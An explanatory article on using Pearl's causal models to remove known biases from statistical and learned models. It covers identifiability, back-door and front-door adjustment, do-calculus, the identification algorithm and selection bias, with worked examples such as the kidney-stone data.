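# Removing Known Biases from Statistical and Learned Models with Causal Models

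## What it means to remove a bias from a model

A statistical model estimates a quantity from data. A learned model, such as a classifier or a language model, uses patterns in its training data to produce predictions, scores or text. Both can have a bias, which is an error that repeatedly goes in the same direction. Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove it. For example, a telephone survey misses people without telephones at any sample size. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Judea Pearl began to develop a way to describe the causal process behind a dataset with a diagram or a set of equations. An analyst can often use such a description to work out whether a calculation will correct the bias and what data it needs, or to prove that no calculation will.

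The simplest proposal is to subtract the bias: if a scale reads two kilograms too high, one subtracts two kilograms from each reading. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2020), in *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made by algorithms*, considered this idea for formulas of the form y = ax + b. He was answering an op-ed by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who held that such formulas contain nothing about race or sex and that "debiasing" them really means adding bias. Gelman replied that if the input x is biased, then ax + b is biased too, and that subtracting the bias of x would fix this. But the size of the bias is usually unknown and changes over time and between settings, so a correction can make things worse. Gelman still saw no reason why a correction could not at least reduce the bias.

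Finding the size of a bias requires looking at the bias mechanism, the part of the causal process that makes an estimate, prediction or decision differ systematically from its target. The target depends on the kind of bias, and Gelman complained that the word "bias" is vague.

### Three things called bias

In statistics, the bias of an estimate is the gap between its expected value and the quantity it estimates. *Dissecting Causal Biases* (Binkytė, Zhioua and Turki, 2023) uses the word this way. Such a bias can sometimes be removed exactly, because its size can be derived mathematically. For example, the variance of a random sample of ten, computed by dividing by ten, is on average 10% below the population variance, and multiplying it by 10/9 removes the bias.

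People also call a decision biased when something influences it that shouldn't. Traag and Waltman (2024), in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, define bias as an unjustified direct causal effect, and they add that data cannot settle whether an effect is justified, because that is an ethical question. They also show how easily the different meanings of "bias" are confused. If a study finds that women do better at poker than men and reports a "gender bias", the phrase might mean that the study measured performance inaccurately, that players depart from optimal play, or that they treat one sex unfairly.

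In machine learning, removing a bias can also mean stopping a model from relying on a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but should not affect the output. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus et al., 2018) mentions language systems that associate men with "computer programmer" and women with "homemaker". Such a system may describe its training text accurately, so the bias need not be an estimation error. The association causes harm when someone uses it to rank job applicants.

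One study can involve more than one of these senses of bias. Binkytė and colleagues describe a hypothetical hiring system in which wealthier candidates tend to be more conservative and also have better schooling, which helps them get selected. If an auditor who suspects political favouritism compares the selection rates of conservatives and liberals, the difference will include the effect of wealth. The auditor's estimate of the unjustified influence of politics is then itself biased in the statistician's sense.

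Saying that a bias has been "removed" means nothing until someone states a target quantity, which is the probability or effect they want to know. For an estimate, the target is the true value in a named population. For a spurious cue, it might be the change in the output when only the cue changes. For an unjustified influence, it is an effect, and one has to specify which one, such as the direct or total effect. In the 1971 case Griggs v. Duke Power Co., the US Supreme Court ruled that the company's business needs did not justify its high-school diploma requirement, which disadvantaged applicants of some races. Traag and Waltman classify this as a bias about diplomas that produces a racial disparity in hiring. An auditor would therefore find something to remove if the target were the total effect of race on hiring, but not if it were the direct effect.

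Commenters on Gelman's post ran into the same problem when they disagreed about the target, a dispute that statistics could not have resolved. One held that a lending formula chosen to maximise profit is unbiased by definition. Another pointed to the Boston Red Sox baseball team, which hired no black player until 1959 and may well have been maximising profit, given its fans. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) treats the question as a separate input to the analysis, alongside the data and the causal assumptions.

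### Writing the mechanism down

Ordinary algebra is poorly suited to expressing causal assumptions. In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, Pearl gave the example of a storm and a barometer. The storm makes the barometer fall and not the reverse, but an equation linking the two holds in both directions.

A structural causal model specifies the direction of causation. It consists of an equation for each variable, written as a function of the variable's direct causes and an unobserved noise term, and a probability distribution over the noise terms. In a small example from Pearl and Bareinboim, Z depends only on its noise, X on Z and noise, and Y on X and noise. The causal graph of this model has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, Z → X → Y, and no cycles. The missing arrows represent the strong assumptions. For example,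 leaving Z out of the equation for Y means that changing Z makes no difference to Y as long as X and the noise term for Y stay the same. A dashed two-headed arrow usually connects variables that share an unmeasured cause.

Pearl's framework is one of several for causal inference. *Causal Inference* (2025), a review, compares three of them and translates assumptions and results from one to another.

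The equations add to ordinary probability a way to represent an action. Pearl writes do(x) for setting a variable X to x by intervention, as opposed to observing that it equals x. To compute the result, the analyst replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves everything else unchanged. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with two dice, of which a player sees only the sum and the difference. If the player observes a sum of 2, both dice must show 1, so the difference is zero. If someone intervenes to report a sum of 2 whatever the dice show, the probability of a zero difference stays at 1/6.

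The distinction matters more in an invented medical case by the same authors. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. With a drug, all the resistant patients survive and all the others die; without it, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors prescribe the drug mostly to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients have. In the records, 74% of those who took the drug survived, against 32% of those who did not. If everyone took it, 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. Comparing survival rates in the records therefore gives an apparent gain of 42 percentage points, while the drug's average effect is a loss of 15. The bias is 57 points, and someone who knew all the equations could subtract it.

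With linear equations the size of the bias has a formula. Take a model that Loftus and colleagues use, with Z as a common cause:

Z = U_Z  
A = αZ + U_A  
Y = βA + γZ + U_Y

The U's are independent noise terms with variance 1. Raising A by one unit through intervention raises Y by β on average. Among observed cases, a one-unit difference in A is associated with an average difference in Y of β + αγ/(1 + α²), because cases with different A also tend to have different Z. The simple proposal amounts to subtracting the extra term, αγ/(1 + α²). Computing that term requires α and γ, the coefficients on Z, which an analyst usually can't get without data on Z.

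### Paths that carry association

A graph is useful even without coefficients, because it determines which variables can be associated in the data and what happens to the association when the analyst conditions on something, that is, looks only at cases with the same value of it. Every path through a graph consists of three simple shapes:

- A chain, A → B → C. In a hypothetical example from Traag and Waltman, gender affects a researcher's productivity, which affects faculty position. Among researchers with equal productivity, gender and position are unrelated. The middle variable is a mediator.
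- A fork, A ← B → C. Wealth affects both political belief and selection in the hiring example, so the two go together even if neither affects the other. Wealth is a confounder, and conditioning on it removes the association it creates.
- A collider, A → B ← C. Two dice are unrelated until someone reveals their sum. Given a sum of 7, a 3 on one die means a 4 on the other.

The collider behaves in the opposite way to the other two, and this is why "control for everything you have" is bad advice.

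Pearl's d-separation rule combines these shapes to cover longer paths. A set S of variables blocks a path if the path has a chain or fork whose middle variable is in S, or a collider that is outside S and has no descendant in S. If S blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given S in any data that the graph can produce. To see why descendants matter, suppose a player wins a prize whenever the sum of the dice is above nine. Learning only that the player won is enough to link the dice, since the prize is an effect of the sum.

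### When a bias is removable

The drug example was easy because its authors wrote the equations themselves. In practice an analyst has a graph at best, plus data on some of the variables. Whether that is enough is a question with a precise form. Pearl and Bareinboim call a target quantity Q identifiable, given a set of assumptions, if any two fully specified models M₁ and M₂ that satisfy the assumptions also satisfy

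P(M₁) = P(M₂) ⇒ Q(M₁) = Q(M₂),

where P is the distribution of the observed data. In words, two models that fit the graph and the data must agree on the target. A bias is removable when its target quantity is identifiable. This asks less than recovering the whole process: *Learning Structural Causal Models through Deep Generative Models* (2024), a review, separates identifying a single quantity from identifying the graph or the full model.

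The smallest failure needs one coin. Let U be a fair coin that nobody records, and let X = U. The graph allows X to affect Y and allows U to affect both. In one model Y = X. In another Y = U. Either way, half the cases have X = Y = 0 and half have X = Y = 1, so the data are identical. Now set X to 1 by intervention. In the model where Y = X, Y is certain to be 1. In the model where Y = U, the coin still decides, and the probability that Y is 1 is 1/2. A proof by Tucci (2013), in *An Information Theoretic Measure of Judea Pearl's Identifiability and Causal Influence*, uses a close relative, in which Y is 1 only when X and U both are. It gives a third answer for the average effect of X:

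| Equation for Y | Observed data | Chance of Y = 1 after do(X = 1) | Chance of Y = 1 after do(X = 0) | Average effect of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = X | X = Y, half 0 and half 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Y = U | the same | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Y = X and U | the same | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

A larger sample cannot distinguish the three models, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the distribution of X and Y, which is the same under all three. Recording U would not help either, because X and U never differ here, so the data would contain no case where Y could match one but not the other. An experiment that sets X at random would distinguish Y = X from Y = U after a handful of trials.

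The failure does not depend on the example's lack of cases with X = 1 and Y = 0. *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (Huang and Valtorta, 2012) excludes such gaps by defining identifiability only over data in which every combination of observed values has a probability above zero. Bareinboim and colleagues construct two models with the same graph and the same data, in which all four combinations of X and Y occur, yet the probability of Y = 1 after do(X = 1) is 5/8 in one and 1/4 in the other.

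The same authors prove that for any structural causal model, there is another that yields the same observational data but different effects of interventions. Causal conclusions from observational data therefore always rest on causal assumptions, but modest assumptions can be enough. If the graph is right and no two variables in it share an unmeasured cause, the data determine the effect of every intervention, through adjustment formulas that use only observed probabilities. When there are unmeasured common causes, whether the data determine an effect depends on the graph. Pearl's do-calculus settles each case with three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x) into ones that do not. Pearl and Bareinboim explain that the rules are complete for causal effects, meaning that if they cannot eliminate the do, no formula in the observed probabilities gives the effect. The analyst then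 needs an experiment, more measurements or a further assumption such as linearity.

### How much of the mechanism one has to know

A bias can be "known" in more or less detail. At minimum, we know only the causal graph, which shows which variables affect which and where there may be unmeasured common causes. In his review *"The Book of Why" by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), Gelman described causal statements of this kind as on/off rather than "how much", and thought that science needs both. The graph alone is enough when we can estimate all the necessary quantities from the data, as in most corrections for confounding.

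The causal graph has to come at least partly from somewhere other than the data. Bareinboim and colleagues give two models, one with the chain X → Z → Y and one with the chain reversed, that generate exactly the same observations, even though X affects Y only in the first. Data can rule out some graphs, but Traag and Waltman caution that several will typically remain.

Other corrections need both the graph and the probabilities of the bias mechanism. Suppose a clinic's records miss some cases of a disease but contain no false diagnoses, and 8% of patients have a recorded diagnosis. With only the graph, which has an arrow from true disease to recorded disease, the true rate could be anything from 8% upward. If a separate check shows that the records miss one case in five, the true rate is 0.08/0.8, or 10%. Corrections for mislabelled outcomes and for skewed samples often have this form, and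 Gelman's objection applies most strongly to them because somebody has to find the probabilities.

The most demanding corrections involve counterfactuals and need the model's full equations. A counterfactual is the value a variable would have taken for the same individual had another variable been different, such as whether a bank would have granted this applicant's loan had she been a man. Bareinboim and colleagues show why probabilities aren't enough to answer such questions. In their example, a coin decides who gets a treatment, and half the patients recover in both the treated and untreated groups. This could happen because the treatment has no effect on anyone, or because it saves half the patients and kills the other half, who would have recovered without it. A randomised trial gives the same result under both models. Yet for a patient who took the treatment and died, the chance of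 survival without it is 0 in the first model and 1 in the second.

No trial, however large, could distinguish these two models, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. Loftus and colleagues conclude more generally that equations containing unobserved noise are untestable without further assumptions that are themselves untestable. A correction meant to guarantee fairness to each individual, rather than on average across a group, has to rely on such equations.

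## Which adjustments remove confounding

Between 1972 and 1985, a group of London hospitals treated 350 kidney-stone patients with open surgery and another 350 with a keyhole operation. Open surgery (treatment A) cured 78% of its patients and the keyhole operation (treatment B) cured 83%. *Confounding*, a post on the website of the computer scientist Léon Bottou, explains why this comparison misleads. The doctors tried to avoid open surgery unless the stones were very large, and large stones are harder to treat with either operation. Stone size is therefore a confounder, and among patients with stones of similar size, A did better:

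| Stone size | Cured by A | Cured by B | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) | 357 |
| Large | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 343 |
| All | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) | 700 |

Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. To resolve it here, take as the target quantity the cure rate if all 700 patients had received A, and the same for B. Adjustment estimates each rate by averaging the cure rates for small and large stones, weighted by how common each size is among all the patients:

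A: (357/700)(81/87) + (343/700)(192/263) ≈ 83.3%  
B: (357/700)(234/270) + (343/700)(55/80) ≈ 77.9%

After adjustment, A is 5.4 points ahead instead of 4.6 behind. The raw rates are also averages over the two stone sizes, but each treatment's rate is weighted by the stone sizes of its own patients, and 25% of A's patients had small stones, against 77% of B's. *Causal Confirmation Measures* works through the same data and writes these weights as P(g | x), the share of patients given treatment x who had stones of size g. Adjustment replaces them with P(g), the share of all patients who had stones of that size.

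The bias can also be calculated separately. *Causal Bias Quantification for Continuous Treatments* (Detommaso, Brückner and colleagues, 2021) writes an observed difference as the effect on those who received the treatment plus a bias, which is the difference the two groups would have shown without it. If stone size is the only confounder, B would have cured 73.2% of the patients who received A. A cured 78.0% of them, so its effect on them was +4.8 points. B cured 82.6% of its own patients, who had easier cases, so the bias is 73.2 − 82.6 = −9.4 points. The effect and the bias add up to the observed difference of −4.6 points.

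### The back-door criterion

The back-door criterion, which Pearl introduced in the 1990s, determines which variables to adjust for. A set of variables Z satisfies it for the effect of X on Y if

- no variable in Z is a descendant of X, and
- Z blocks every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X.

Paths of this kind are called back-door paths, and they can create an association between X and Y that is not an effect of X. The kidney-stone graph has one, treatment ← stone size → cure, and adjusting for stone size blocks it.

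The adjustment formula follows in three steps. By the ordinary rules of probability,

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x)).

Since X does not affect Z, setting X leaves the distribution of Z unchanged, so P(z | do(x)) = P(z). And since Z blocks every back-door path, any association between X and Y that remains among cases with the same z is due to the effect of X. Setting X to x then gives the same probabilities as observing x, so P(y | do(x), z) = P(y | x, z). Substituting both gives

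P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

The ban on descendants of X matters when estimating how much a college degree raises earnings, an example discussed in *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (Hünermund and Bareinboim, 2019). In the paper's graph, socio-economic background affects both getting a degree and earnings, and adjusting for it is enough to remove the confounding. Also adjusting for job type, by comparing people in the same type of job, would bias the estimate. A degree affects what job someone gets, and unmeasured factors affect both job and earnings, so job type is a collider, and adjusting for it creates a non-causal association between degrees and earnings. It also removes part of the effect, because a degree raises earnings partly through the job.

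It is less certain that adjusting for stone size is enough in the London data. The post on Bottou's website notes that the availability of an experienced surgeon could have influenced both the choice of operation and its success, and could reverse the result again. *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither* gives correlations of 0.06 between treatment and cure, 0.20 between stone size and cure, and 0.52 between stone size and treatment. In a linear regression, adjusting for stone size flips the sign of the association between treatment and cure because the product of stone size's correlations with the two, about 0.10, exceeds the raw correlation of 0.06. The adjusted association in favour of A is about as weak as the raw one in favour of B. By the same arithmetic, a hidden variable could cancel it with a correlation of only about 0.25 with both treatment and cure among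 patients with stones of similar size.

### Weighting and positivity

Inverse-probability weighting is another way to compute the back-door formula. Since P(x, y, z) = P(z) P(x | z) P(y | x, z), the formula is equivalent to

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(x, y, z) / P(x | z).

Each patient counts as one over the probability of receiving the treatment they did, given their stone size. Of the 357 patients with small stones, 87 received A, so each of those 87 counts as 357/87, or about 4.1 patients. Of the 343 with large stones, 263 received A, so each of those counts as 343/263, or about 1.3. With these weights, the 81 cures among small-stone patients who received A and the 192 among large-stone patients add up to about 583 out of 700, again 83.3%.

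There is no reason to prefer weighting with two stone sizes, but with thirty covariates most combinations of values would have one patient or none, and a model of the propensity score, P(x | z), can replace the separate groups. Matching, regression and weighting can give different answers in a small sample, but Pearl (2012) notes in *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates* that they are equivalent in a large one. Switching between them therefore does not fix an analysis that adjusts for the wrong variables.

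All of these methods need positivity. For the back-door formula, this means that P(x | z) must be above zero for every z that occurs in the population: some patients with small stones must receive A, and some must receive B. Estimates become unstable well before the probability reaches zero. The following table shows what would happen to the adjusted cure rate for A if fewer patients with small stones had received it, assuming that the true cure rates equal the observed ones:

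| Small-stone patients given A | Weight of each | Standard error of A's adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|
| 87 (actual) | 4.1 | 1.9 points |
| 20 | 17.9 | 3.2 points |
| 5 | 71.4 | 5.9 points |
| 1 | 357 | 13 points |
| 0 | undefined | undefined |

With only one such patient, the estimate would be 87% if the operation succeeded and 36% if it failed. With none, the data would be compatible with any value between the two, and a larger sample from the same hospitals would not narrow the range. An analyst could still produce an estimate by assuming, for instance, that A's advantage is the same for small stones as for large ones. That would predict a 91% cure rate for A on small stones, close to the actual 93%, but the estimate would depend on the assumption rather than on data from such patients.

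Analysts often cap the largest weights or drop the groups in which one treatment is rare. Capping the weights reintroduces some of the confounding, while dropping groups limits the estimated effect to the remaining patients.

### Adjustments that add bias

Adjusting for everything measured before the treatment can go wrong in two ways, even though the treatment cannot have affected any of it.

Suppose that the kidney-stone records also included whether each patient had a scan some years earlier. Wealthier patients were more likely to have had a scan and also more likely to get the keyhole operation. Patients with a certain underlying illness were more likely to have had a scan and less likely to be cured. Nobody recorded wealth or the illness. Drawn with the two unrecorded causes at the top, this part of the graph has the shape of an M:

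treatment ← wealth → scan ← illness → cure

The scan is a collider, a common effect of wealth and illness, though it resembles a confounder because it came before the treatment and correlates with both treatment and cure. It blocks the path through wealth and illness unless the analyst adjusts for it. Among patients who had a scan, those who were not wealthy are more likely to have been ill, so adjusting for the scan links treatment to cure along that path, which is called M-bias.

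The size of M-bias depends on all four arrows in the M. Take a linear model in which every variable has variance 1, each arrow has coefficient k, and the treatment has no effect. Without adjustment, the estimated effect is correctly zero. After adjusting for the collider, the estimate is −k⁴/(1 − k⁴), which is about −0.32 for k = 0.7, −0.07 for k = 0.5, and −0.01 for k = 0.3. M-bias is therefore serious mainly when all four arrows are strong.

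Hünermund and Bareinboim give a larger graph with five covariates, one of which is a collider of this kind. Eleven sets of covariates remove the confounding, and none contains the collider. The smallest set has only one variable, so an analyst who has the graph could skip collecting the other four. Software can list all the sets that remove the confounding.

The other danger comes from variables that affect only the treatment. Suppose some hospitals had the equipment for keyhole surgery and others did not, and that this made no difference to patients except through the operation they received. In Pearl's linear model, Z is such a variable, U is an unmeasured confounder, and all variables have variance 1:

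X = aZ + bU + noise  
Y = eX + cU + noise

The effect of X on Y is e. A regression of Y on X alone gives e + bc, so the bias is bc. Adding Z to the regression gives e + bc/(1 − a²), which multiplies the bias by 1/(1 − a²). With a = 0.8 and b = c = 0.5, the bias rises from 0.25 to 0.69.

This happens because some of the variation in X comes from Z, which is harmless, and some comes from U, which also affects Y. Comparing only cases with the same Z removes much of the harmless variation, so U accounts for a larger share of what remains.

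Many variables affect both the treatment and the outcome. Pearl shows that if Z also affects Y directly, with coefficient d, and all the coefficients are positive, adjusting for Z reduces the bias only if d/a is at least bc/(1 − a²). In the example, d would have to be at least 0.56. The best predictors of the treatment are thus the riskiest to adjust for when some confounding remains. They also bring P(x | z) closer to zero or one, which weakens positivity.

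This result contradicted common advice. A 2007 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* had recommended including variables that predict the treatment, whether or not they predict the outcome. The statistician Donald Rubin had described leaving out observed covariates as "non-scientific ad hockery". Pearl instead recommends ranking covariates by their importance for the outcome. His result holds less generally in nonlinear models, where adjusting for a variable like Z can reduce existing bias or introduce bias where there was none.

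Data alone often cannot show which adjustments remove confounding, so someone has to know how the treatment was chosen. Pearl notes that if U is unobserved and X is continuous, a model in which Z affects only X can fit exactly the same data as a model in which Z affects both X and Y.

### The front-door criterion

When nobody has measured the confounder, there may be no set of variables that satisfies the back-door criterion. The effect can still be identifiable if the data include a mediator M that meets three conditions:

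- every directed path from X to Y passes through M,
- there is no open back-door path from X to M, and
- X blocks every back-door path from M to Y.

This is the front-door criterion. The standard example is smoking (X), tar deposits in the lungs (M) and lung cancer (Y), with an unmeasured gene that affects both smoking and cancer. The method estimates the effect of smoking on tar and the effect of tar on cancer, and then combines them. No confounder distorts the effect of smoking on tar, so it is just P(m | x). The effect of tar on cancer has one back-door path, tar ← smoking ← gene → cancer, and adjusting for smoking blocks it. Together these give the front-door formula:

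P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, m) P(x′).

The symbol x′ runs over all values of X, because the inner sum is a back-door adjustment for smoking.

Here is an invented case. Half of a population smokes, and 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have tar deposits. Cancer rates are as follows:

| | Tar | No tar |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 70% | 50% |
| Non-smokers | 40% | 20% |

The raw cancer rates are 66% for smokers and 24% for non-smokers, a difference of 42 points. Averaging each column over smokers and non-smokers gives a cancer rate of 55% with tar and 35% without. If everyone smoked, 80% would have tar, and the cancer rate would be 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 35% = 51%. If nobody smoked, it would be 39%. Smoking therefore raises the cancer rate by 12 points, and the gene accounts for the other 30.

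*An expanded version of the front door criterion* (2024) describes a linear version with two regressions, one of the mediator M on the treatment X and one of the outcome Y on both M and X. The effect of X on Y is the coefficient on X in the first regression times the coefficient on M in the second, which here is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The paper also states the positivity requirement, P(x, m) > 0. There must be some smokers without tar and some non-smokers with it, so the method fails if the treatment completely determines the mediator.

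The front-door criterion rarely fits real problems. *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) calls it virtually absent from the social sciences and reports an objection by the economist Guido Imbens to the smoking example. The gene might also affect how readily a person accumulates tar, or a hazardous workplace could cause both tar deposits and cancer, and either would violate the criterion's conditions. *On Testability of the Front-Door Model via Verma Constraints* (2022) adds that the conditions cannot be tested with data on only the treatment, mediator and outcome, although a suitable fourth variable can make a test possible.

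Applications of front-door adjustment include a study, mentioned by Hünermund and Bareinboim, of how sharing a ride affects tipping on apps such as Uber and Lyft. *Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional* (2025) describes an application in emergency medicine that used the time from dispatch to clot-dissolving treatment as the mediator. The estimators in Guo, Benkeser and Nabi's *Flexible Nonparametric Inference for Causal Effects under the Front-Door Model* (2023) work with machine learning and can avoid modelling the distribution of the mediator, which helps when the mediator is continuous or consists of many variables. *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) deals with a mediator that is itself confounded.

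### The three rules of do-calculus

Both formulas are special cases of do-calculus, which works on any causal graph. Its three rules state when an expression containing do(x) equals a simpler one. Here X, Y, Z and W are non-overlapping sets of variables, and X and W may be empty.

Under **Rule 1**, we can add or remove an observation of Z if Z carries no further information about Y once X is set and W is known.

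P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w)

The rule applies if X and W block every path between Z and Y after one deletes all arrows into X.

Under Rule 2 of the do-calculus, setting Z is equivalent to observing it when predicting Y if every open path between Z and Y starts with an arrow out of Z.

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w)

The rule applies if X and W block every path between Z and Y in the graph left after deleting all arrows into X and all arrows out of Z. The only paths from Z in that graph are back-door paths.

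**Rule 3: adding or removing an action.** Setting Z makes no difference if Z has no effect on Y under the given conditions.

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w)

The rule applies if X and W block every path between Z and Y after we delete all arrows into X, and then all arrows into the members of Z that are not ancestors of W.

The back-door derivation above used rule 3 to replace P(z | do(x)) with P(z), and rule 2 to replace P(y | do(x), z) with P(y | x, z). The front-door formula takes a few more steps:

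1. Probability theory gives P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | do(x)) P(y | do(x), m).
2. Rule 2 turns P(m | do(x)) into P(m | x).
3. Rule 2 turns P(y | do(x), m) into P(y | do(x), do(m)), and rule 3 reduces this to P(y | do(m)), since smoking affects cancer only through tar.
4. Back-door adjustment turns P(y | do(m)) into Σ_x′ P(y | x′, m) P(x′).

### The identification algorithm

Tikka and Karvanen (2018), in *Identifying Causal Effects with the R Package causaleffect*, point out that the rules of do-calculus do not directly show whether an effect is identifiable. Someone who fails to find a derivation may have overlooked one. An identification algorithm, such as the one in their package, determines whether the effect is identifiable.

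The algorithm takes in a target quantity, such as P(y | do(x)), and a causal graph in which two-headed arrows stand for unmeasured common causes. It needs no data at this stage. It returns either a formula in the observed probabilities or a report of failure. Shpitser (2023), in *When does the ID algorithm fail?*, describes a modern version, which works roughly as follows:

1. Keep the outcome and every variable that affects it along a path that avoids the treatment. In the front-door graph, these are M and Y.
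2. Divide the kept variables into districts, which are groups connected by two-headed arrows. M and Y form separate districts, because the graph's only two-headed arrow connects X and Y, and X is no longer there.
3. For each district, return to the full graph and try to "fix" all the variables outside the district, one at a time. Fixing a variable means deleting the arrows into it and dividing by its conditional probability, as in inverse-probability weighting. This is allowed only if no descendant of the variable is also connected to it by a path of two-headed arrows.
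4. Multiply the resulting expressions and sum over the kept variables other than the outcome.

For the district M, the algorithm fixes Y and then X, which leaves P(m | x). For the district Y, it cannot fix X first, because Y is a descendant of X and a two-headed arrow connects them. It can fix M first, which deletes the arrow from X to M. Y is then no longer a descendant of X, so the algorithm can fix X. The result is Σ_x′ P(y | x′, m) P(x′), and the final step gives the front-door formula. Because fixing only deletes arrows, it can never make another variable unfixable. The algorithm therefore never has to backtrack, and it runs quickly even on large graphs.

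If X affects Y directly and a two-headed arrow also connects them, as in the coin example, there is no mediator to fix first. X therefore stays unfixable, and the algorithm reports failure. Shpitser also gives a graph in which the effect of setting two treatments together is identifiable, but the effect of setting one of them alone is not. This counterexample refuted a published graphical test for failure, but not the algorithm.

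### What a failure proves

Shpitser and Pearl proved in *Identification of Joint Interventional Distributions in Recursive Semi-Markovian Causal Models* (2006) that do-calculus and the identification algorithm are complete, meaning that they yield a formula for every identifiable effect. Huang and Valtorta reached the same result independently that year in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*. They showed that their algorithm succeeds for every identifiable effect and that each of its steps follows from the three rules of do-calculus and ordinary probability. They also showed that rule 1 follows from the other two. *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2012) extends completeness to effects within a subgroup, such as patients with a given symptom.

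Because the algorithm is complete, the effect is not identifiable when the algorithm fails. Without further assumptions, no estimator, whether a regression or a neural network, can recover the effect from any amount of the same kind of data. The analyst then needs a different kind of data or further assumptions rather than a better estimator.

The theorem assumes that the analyst has one dataset containing all the observed variables, or certain combinations of experiments. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, confirmed it for those cases but showed that it can fail for other collections of datasets. In their example, the graph is W ← X ← U → Z → T, with U unobserved. One dataset covers X and Z, another X and T, and a third Z and W. No dataset contains both W and T. The three together determine the joint probability of W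 and T, but no sequence of do-calculus steps produces a formula for it.

In the two-valued models used for the proof, the association between W and T equals the X–T association times the Z–W association, divided by the X–Z association. If X and Z are unrelated, this formula becomes zero divided by zero, even though W and T are then also unrelated. Do-calculus can only produce formulas that add, subtract, multiply and divide, and no single formula of that kind covers every case. If the three rules of do-calculus fail, an analyst combining several partial datasets therefore can't conclude that the data don't determine the answer.

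Completeness also assumes that the equations may take any form. Restricting their form can make an unidentifiable effect identifiable, as in the linear model from the discussion of bias amplification. In that model, the covariance of Z and Y is ae, and the covariance of Z and X is a. Dividing the first by the second gives e, the true effect, without any data on U. Economists call Z an instrumental variable. Using Z this way removes the bias that adjusting for Z nearly triples, provided that the equations are linear and Z affects Y only through X. Hünermund and Bareinboim note that if an analyst replaces linearity with the weaker assumption that Z doesn't raise treatment for some people and lower it for others, the data identify the average effect only for the people whose treatment depends on Z.

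## Recovering a population from a skewed sample

The corrections for confounding treat the data as a random sample of the population of interest, but the sample is often skewed. For example, in a study of whether a training programme raises earnings, people with high incomes may be more willing to report them. The resulting error is called selection bias.

A causal graph represents selection with a selection node S, which equals 1 for people in the dataset and 0 for everyone else. Each variable that directly affects entry into the dataset has an arrow into S. The target quantity, such as P(y | x), concerns the whole population, but the data only give probabilities among people with S = 1, such as P(y | x, S = 1). In the training study, X is taking part in the programme, Y = 1 means high earnings, and the graph is X → Y → S.

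### Why randomising the treatment does not help

Randomisation removes the arrows into X but not the arrows into S. Suppose a trial gives a useless drug to 100 patients and a placebo to another 100, and half of each group recovers. If half of the drug patients who did not recover drop out before the final examination, 50 of the remaining 75 drug patients have recovered, or 67%, against 50% for the placebo. Here S is a collider, and anyone who analyses only the completed cases is conditioning on it.

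*Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) points out a less visible collider that matters even when only the outcome affects selection. The outcome Y is a common effect of X and the unobserved noise term in Y's own equation, and S is a descendant of Y, so selection creates an association between X and the noise. For example, among people who report their earnings, those without training will tend to have had other advantages.

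A trial can also start with an unrepresentative group. *Adjustment Criteria for Generalizing Experimental Findings* (Correa, Tian and Bareinboim, 2019) discusses randomised trials by the US Food and Drug Administration in which young people on antidepressants had about twice as many suicidal thoughts and behaviours as the control groups. The agency issued a strict warning. Reports then suggested that prescriptions had fallen and suicidal events had risen in that age group, and several observational studies found a lower risk among treated patients. The trial results may have differed from those of the observational studies because the trials excluded young people with a high initial risk of suicide, or because the participants differed from ordinary patients in ethnicity, race and income.

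### When the sample is enough

A correction for P(y | x) exists when any two models that fit the graph and agree on the distribution of the selected data also agree on P(y | x). Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl call this s-recoverability. They prove that, without external data or further assumptions, P(y | x) is s-recoverable if and only if Y is independent of the selection indicator S given X.

The "if" half follows because independence means that P(y | x) = P(y | x, S = 1). This includes the case where X alone causes selection. If a survey reaches three times as many trained as untrained people, its estimate of how common training is will be wrong, but its estimates of earnings within each group will be right.

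It also covers some cases in which another variable drives selection. People who live near the training centre may be more likely to enrol and to answer its survey, which gives the path S ← distance → training → earnings. Conditioning on training blocks this path. But if motivation affects both enrolment and earnings, the graph also contains the path S ← distance → training ← motivation → earnings, on which training is a collider. Conditioning on training opens that path, so P(y | x) is no longer recoverable.

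### Two populations with the same sample

The "only if" half means that no method can work when the condition fails, and the proof constructs two populations that produce the same data. Suppose half of the trained people and half of the untrained people in a population of 1,000 have high earnings. High earners report their earnings with probability 0.9 and everyone else with probability 0.3. The sample then contains 450 high earners and 150 others, so 75% of the sample has high earnings.

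In a second population, 75% have high earnings and everyone reports with probability 0.6. This also produces a sample of 450 high earners and 150 others. Both populations fit the graph, because the arrow from Y to S means only that Y may affect S. The response rate is also the same, so no estimator can distinguish the two populations.

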